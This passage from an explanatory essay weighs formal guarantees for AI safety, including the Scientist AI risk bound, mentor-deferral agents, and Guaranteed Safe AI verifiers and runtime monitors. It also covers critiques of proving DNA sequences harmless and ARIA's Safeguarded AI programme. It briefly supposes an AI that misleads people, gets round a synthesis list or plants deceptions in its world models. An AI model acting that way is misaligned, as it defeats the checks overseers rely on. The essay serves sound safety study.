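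Their safety theorem concerns a network behind a filter, which withholds any answer that the network itself expects to raise the risk of a specified harm too much. A network is dangerous if, even with the filter, using it would raise that risk above a set limit, as judged by the posterior. The theorem sorts networks into bands by how well they score in training and uses two numbers:

- R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band, among networks with random starting weights.
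- C is the most by which training multiplies that share in any band.

The chance that training produces a dangerous network is then at most C times R. If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a thousand. If C is a million, the theorem allows a chance of 100 percent.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the strength of its result depends on the sizes of C and R. Bengio and colleagues assume that C is finite, argue that both are small, and acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. In their example, the network has to approve harmful chatbot replies 100 times for each of 100 users. If 1 percent of networks make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and independence is doubtful because a single misconception, such as that flattery is harmless,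 could cause thousands of these errors.

The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a network for the effects of its answers, so training does not directly favour dangerous answers. This is plausible but unproved. The proposed search for dangerous networks within a band could refute a claim that R is small but could not prove it.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves more about a more idealised system. Its Bayesian agent hands control to a trusted mentor when it is too uncertain. The agent's own policy never triggers an event with a simple description before a mentor has triggered it, and in the long run the agent does about as well per step as the best mentor. The paper leaves computable approximations to future work, so its proof doesn't yet cover a program anyone could run.

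### What holds on the first day

| Approach | What is proved before the system runs | Main condition or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Listing all combinations | beliefs stay coherent after every report | practical only for small sets of statements |
| Bayesian updating | a limit on total forecasting error | the true hypothesis is on the list |
| Conformal prediction | ranges are right at a chosen average rate | exchangeable cases |
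| Logical induction | coherence and calibration eventually | no useful bound on when |
| 2013 reflection scheme | suitable probabilities exist | no program can compute them |
| Heuristic estimators | nothing yet | no satisfactory definition |
| Scientist AI | a formula for the risk of a dangerous network | two unknown numbers |

An engineer can rely on only the top three rows from the first day, and for large neural networks, only on conformal prediction. It is the best choice when new cases resemble old ones and someone can check enough answers, as with the river gauge. It protects poorly against a rare disaster or an AI that may be trying to mislead people, because neither resembles a random draw from past cases.

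Conformal prediction doesn't provide coherence either. Suppose two networks estimate the same depth from different cameras, each with ranges that are right at least 90 percent of the time. If one outputs 138 to 162 centimetres and the other outputs 170 to 190, at least one range is wrong. Each network can be wrong up to 10 percent of the time, so a system that stored both ranges as beliefs could contradict itself up to 20 percent of the time without violating either guarantee.

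## Does sound reasoning give true beliefs about the world?

A soundness proof guarantees true beliefs only if the reasoner's premises are true. Conformal prediction's guarantee also depends on an assumption, in its case about the photographs, and fails when someone knocks the camera. Mathematicians can choose their premises, but doctors and engineers have to discover theirs and sometimes get them wrong.

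### A flawless reasoner with a wrong premise

Imagine a program that advises doctors on prescriptions. Its only rule of inference is modus ponens, and a verified checker confirms every step. It holds these premises about one patient:

1. The patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots.
2. The patient has an infection that the antibiotic co-trimoxazole treats.
3. Co-trimoxazole does not interact with warfarin.
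4. If 1, 2 and 3 are true, co-trimoxazole is suitable for this patient.

The program infers that co-trimoxazole is suitable. But premise 3 is false. Co-trimoxazole slows the breakdown of warfarin in the body, and patients who take both can bleed dangerously.

The derivation contains no error. The soundness proof is also still correct, because it guarantees a true conclusion only when all four premises are true. A consistency proof wouldn't expose the mistake either, because the four premises don't contradict one another. The program will give the same bad advice for every such patient until someone corrects premise 3.

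### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists have argued about this gap since the 1970s, though for programs rather than beliefs. In a 1979 paper, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which they find mistakes by reading the proof, explaining it to colleagues and reusing its ideas. They thought nobody would do this with proofs about programs, because those are too long and dull. Edsger Dijkstra, who favoured such proofs, called an early version of the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". In a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Omohundro wrote that he still believes the paper set computer science back by decades.

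Proof checkers have since weakened the argument, because a computer can read 17 million dull lines without skipping any. But De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also doubted that anyone could write a reliable specification for a large program that keeps changing, and proof checkers don't address that objection.

In 1985, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a correctness proof shows only that a program agrees with a specification. People write both with some model of the world in mind, and no such proof can show that the model fits the world. Smith recalled that in October 1960 an American early-warning system in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. The designers had not allowed for the moon, and the program may have followed its specification exactly.

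In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification could not, even in theory, guarantee how a machine will perform. Someone can prove a theorem about an algorithm, he said, but a running program is a physical process, and only experience can show how a physical process will behave. Ten computer scientists replied in an angry letter that he had misrepresented their field. The logician Jon Barwise thought both sides had a point and compared program proofs to the rest of applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also proves something about equations rather than steel, but the calculation is still useful.

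Later events supported both Fetzer and his critics. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Many proofs about programs had assumed that memory keeps its contents. Those proofs were still valid, but the assumption was false for many chips. A verified program still leaves an attacker with fewer options, because the attacker has to exploit the chip instead of an ordinary programming error.

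### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework that states its assumptions about the world explicitly. Under Guaranteed Safe AI, which extends Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, a powerful AI doesn't act on the world directly. Its output first has to pass a check that uses three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the output would affect the AI's surroundings.
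- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that the output meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

Suppose that the sluice lets river water out onto the meadow. An AI would like to keep it shut so that the meadow stays dry, but the village floods if the river passes 3.2 metres. The gauge reads 2.0 metres and is accurate to within 10 centimetres. The world model contains one statement about the river, that it rises by at most 30 centimetres an hour while the sluice is shut. The verifier can then work out the following:

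1. The river is now at 2.1 metres or lower.
2. After three hours it will be at 3.0 metres or lower, so the village will be dry.
3. After four hours it could be at 3.3 metres, so the village might flood.

The verifier therefore approves a plan to keep the sluice shut for three hours and rejects a plan to keep it shut for four.

This world model can't predict the river's level, but it only needs to allow for everything that can really happen. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation. It usually also allows for much that can't happen, so it can be vague without being wrong. It would be wrong if a dam broke upstream and the river rose two metres in an hour, which it doesn't allow for. The village would then flood even though the verifier's calculation was correct.

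The guarantees vary in strength. The strongest is a proof that something never happens, for example that two pumps never run at the same time. A weaker one is a proven limit on a probability, such as at most a 1 percent chance that the river rises above 3.2 metres. A calculation that provably approaches such a limit if it runs long enough is weaker still, because nobody knows how far off it is when it stops early. Dalrymple and colleagues rank guarantees on a numbered scale, with these calculations at levels 6 and 7 and proven limits at levels 8 and 9.

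Because the world model may be wrong, Ammann recommends a runtime monitor that compares what happens with what the model allows. If the river rises 40 centimetres in an hour, the model is false and the system opens the sluice. In one design, the verifier only has to prove at each step that a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety, not that the AI's whole plan is safe. That proof needs its own premise about the world, here that opening the sluice lowers the river fast enough.

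### Can anyone prove that a DNA sequence is harmless?

Tegmark and Omohundro named DNA synthesisers among the machines that should not run without a proof, and two critics used this example to show how hard such a proof would be. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that the only precise way to predict what a new virus does to people is to simulate it inside a human body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one specially simplified cell.

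In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what much of the material in human cells does, so nobody could write down the premises. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used program for testing software and is not against formal proof in general.

The advocates replied that they wanted to prove something easier, though they proposed different things. Omohundro wrote that a biosafety board would draw up a list of safe sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. A reader of Dickson's post pointed to machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Ammann suggested comparing every protein of a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, since the virus can't infect anyone if no pair lets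 it in.

| Claim to prove | What the proof has to model | What biologists must still get right |
|---|---|---|
| The machine makes only approved sequences | the machine | every approved sequence is safe |
| The machine never makes a listed pathogen | the machine | every dangerous sequence is on the list |
| A virus can't enter human cells | how pairs of proteins interact | the list of surface proteins, and that entry is the only danger |
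| A sequence is harmless | people, and everything else it could affect | all the biology, and the meaning of "harmless" |

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are right about the last row. Their objection doesn't apply to the first two rows, which mostly require a program to compare strings of letters correctly. Those proofs would be useful, because they would stop an AI from getting round the list. But they show nothing about biology, and whoever writes a list of approved pieces also has to consider what someone could build by joining them.

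Ammann's proposal uses a model of biology and shows how an overapproximation can remove the need to simulate a whole body. The proposal would block some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. It also covers only one kind of harm and would miss cholera bacteria, for example, which make people ill without entering their cells. Ammann concedes that the full plan, which includes a stock of antibodies against each threat, is too hard for current technology.

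### Measurements, machines and Mars

Dickson also objects that a proof about the physical world needs complete data about its starting state. As an example of the difficulty, he cites a Google project that mapped one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann answers that a model can use ranges instead of exact values, as the river model does with its 10-centimetre margin.

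This answer works only if the ranges stay narrow. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small differences grow quickly. If an uncertainty of one millimetre doubles every day, it exceeds a kilometre after 20 days, and the model then allows almost any outcome. Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the approach for well-understood fields where chaos doesn't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. The approach doesn't cover chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation.

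Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a particular machine matches the one in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures that tie a certificate to a particular system, together with hardware that nobody can secretly alter. A signature can show that a design file is unchanged but not that the factory followed the design, so Dickson is right that someone would still have to inspect the machines.

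Dickson's best evidence is the record of Mars missions. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover in 2021, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

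He expected AI to help with proofs, but not with models or specifications until AI was so powerful that the help would come too late. The AI proofs of 2026 don't refute this, because proving a theorem such as the Riemann hypothesis requires no measurements. Ammann expects AI to help with models too, by suggesting changes and finding cases people overlooked. She would keep people in charge of the models, since an AI that wrote them alone could build in its own mistakes or deceptions.

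Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a world model only replaces the problem of showing that the AI is safe with the problem of showing that the model matches reality. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that with this one, other people can at least read and examine them. That is an advantage over leaving the assumptions implicit in a network's weights, though explicit assumptions can still be false.

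In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He also argued that a real guarantee would make a runtime monitor unnecessary, but the guarantee holds only while the world model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. He is right, though, that advocates limit the approach to well-understood fields when they argue that it is feasible, but talk about the dangers of AI in general when they argue that it is important.

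### What Safeguarded AI has produced

The British government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to provide a demonstration through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) set out the belief behind the programme, which is that people will eventually be able to build auditable mathematical models of the physical and social conditions on which human flourishing depends.

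ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the underlying theory. Most concern either mathematical languages for world models or certificates, which are compact objects that make proofs easy to check. The classic certificate is a Lyapunov function. Suppose a pump halves the gap between the actual and intended water levels every minute. The square of the gap is then a Lyapunov function, because it falls to a quarter of its value each minute, whatever the starting level. Checking this one-minute step proves that the gap shrinks towards zero, without simulating the pump for hours. For complicated systems, a neural network can propose the function and a small program can check it. If the pump is clogged, the gap no longer halves and the certificate doesn't apply.

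ARIA has changed its plans for applying this theory. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its applied work to cybersecurity. Ammann, who was running the programme by May 2026, adds in that month's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that governments had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

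The first-round projects on physical systems continued. *ARIA SAGEflex* describes one on AI agents that coordinate electricity use. Grid operators won't adopt these agents without safety guarantees. In another project, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA reports that HASH is now testing applications with industrial partners, but doesn't report a proved guarantee.

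In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its research into seven areas and moved Safeguarded AI from "Mathematics for Safe AI" to a broader area called "Trust Everything, Everywhere". Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, wrote in ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* that every live project would continue exactly as planned, and ARIA says the beliefs behind the old area still hold.

The programme now funds eight cybersecurity projects and accepts further proposals. Under ARIA's current call, teams build software with machine-checked security proofs and must state what they assume about attackers. A separate team then attacks each system. This is sensible because the attackers can test the proof's assumptions. HACMS, an earlier American programme led by Fisher, gives some reason for optimism because its verified software withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people on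 board. However, the proofs covered the security of the software, not the safety of the flight.

Models of the physical world are further behind. In 2025 *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described them as still "challenging to construct". Ammann's example of a successful simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its designers modelled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people, but nobody had proved a limit on the model's error.

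A proof about an AI's outputs can also give false comfort if it doesn't cover the effects of those outputs in the world. The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks cover the advice the networks give to pilots. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran combined an early version of the networks with a simple model of how aircraft move, and found situations in which two aircraft could come dangerously close even though one followed the advice.

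### Premises that people choose and premises they discover

People can state exact premises about things they have defined themselves. In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium chip divided some numbers incorrectly because five entries in one of its internal tables were wrong. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Arithmetic defines the right answer, and the engineers had a complete description of the circuit, so a proof could have covered every possible division. The proof would still have assumed that the factory made the circuit correctly, but chipmakers can test that.

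Sound reasoning leads to true beliefs most directly in mathematics, because nothing physical has to be built. Software comes next, since the definition of a programming language determines what each instruction should do. Omohundro argues that engineers can extend this kind of reasoning to physical machines by designing them to be easy to verify. Chip designers already follow rules that keep transistors within the range where simple models work. The argument doesn't apply to the human body, because nobody designed it to be easy to verify.

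Premises about medicine, the economy or the climate come from data, and people have to revise them. A classical reasoner handles revision badly because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. After someone adds "Co-trimoxazole interacts with warfarin", the old conclusion that the drug is suitable still follows. Someone has to delete premise 3 and withdraw everything that depended on it. Explicit reasoning has a practical benefit here, because a program that has stored its derivations can find all those conclusions automatically.

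Ammann suggests that researchers may have to verify that scientific models are consistent instead of correct. This could reveal that parts of a climate model make incompatible assumptions about the ocean. But a consistent model can still be wrong about the ocean, as the riverside reasoner was consistent on a dry day and wrong about nearly everything.

### How far to trust a proved inference

A belief can be trustworthy even if only the inference is proved sound, as long as there are other good reasons to believe the premises. If the rules are sound, a conclusion can be false only when at least one of the premises behind it is false. So the chance that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the premises' individual chances of being false, even if the errors are correlated.

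Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that the prescribing program is wrong about the patient's warfarin, 1 percent that it is wrong about the infection, 2 percent that it is wrong about the interaction, and 1 percent that premise 4 is wrong. Because the program's rules are sound, its advice can be wrong only if at least one of these premises is wrong, so the chance of wrong advice is at most their sum, 4.1 percent.

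The number of steps doesn't affect the limit, but the number of uncertain premises does. Long chains of reasoning are therefore much safer in mathematics than in medicine. A mathematical proof can run to millions of lines and still depend on only a few axioms. But if a medical conclusion depends on 1,000 measurements, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, those chances add up to 100 percent and the limit is useless.

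The limit also depends on the chances people assign to the premises, which the proof doesn't supply. Pharmacologists could estimate the chance for premise 3 from how often they have corrected similar entries in the database. Premise 4 is harder to judge, because it fails when there is an exception nobody wrote down, such as an allergy. The designers of the radar in Greenland were presumably confident in their premises too, since they hadn't thought of the moon.

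With these figures, improving the data on drug interactions would help most. Halving the data's error rate would lower the limit from 4.1 to 3.1 percent, while another proof about the reasoner would not change it.
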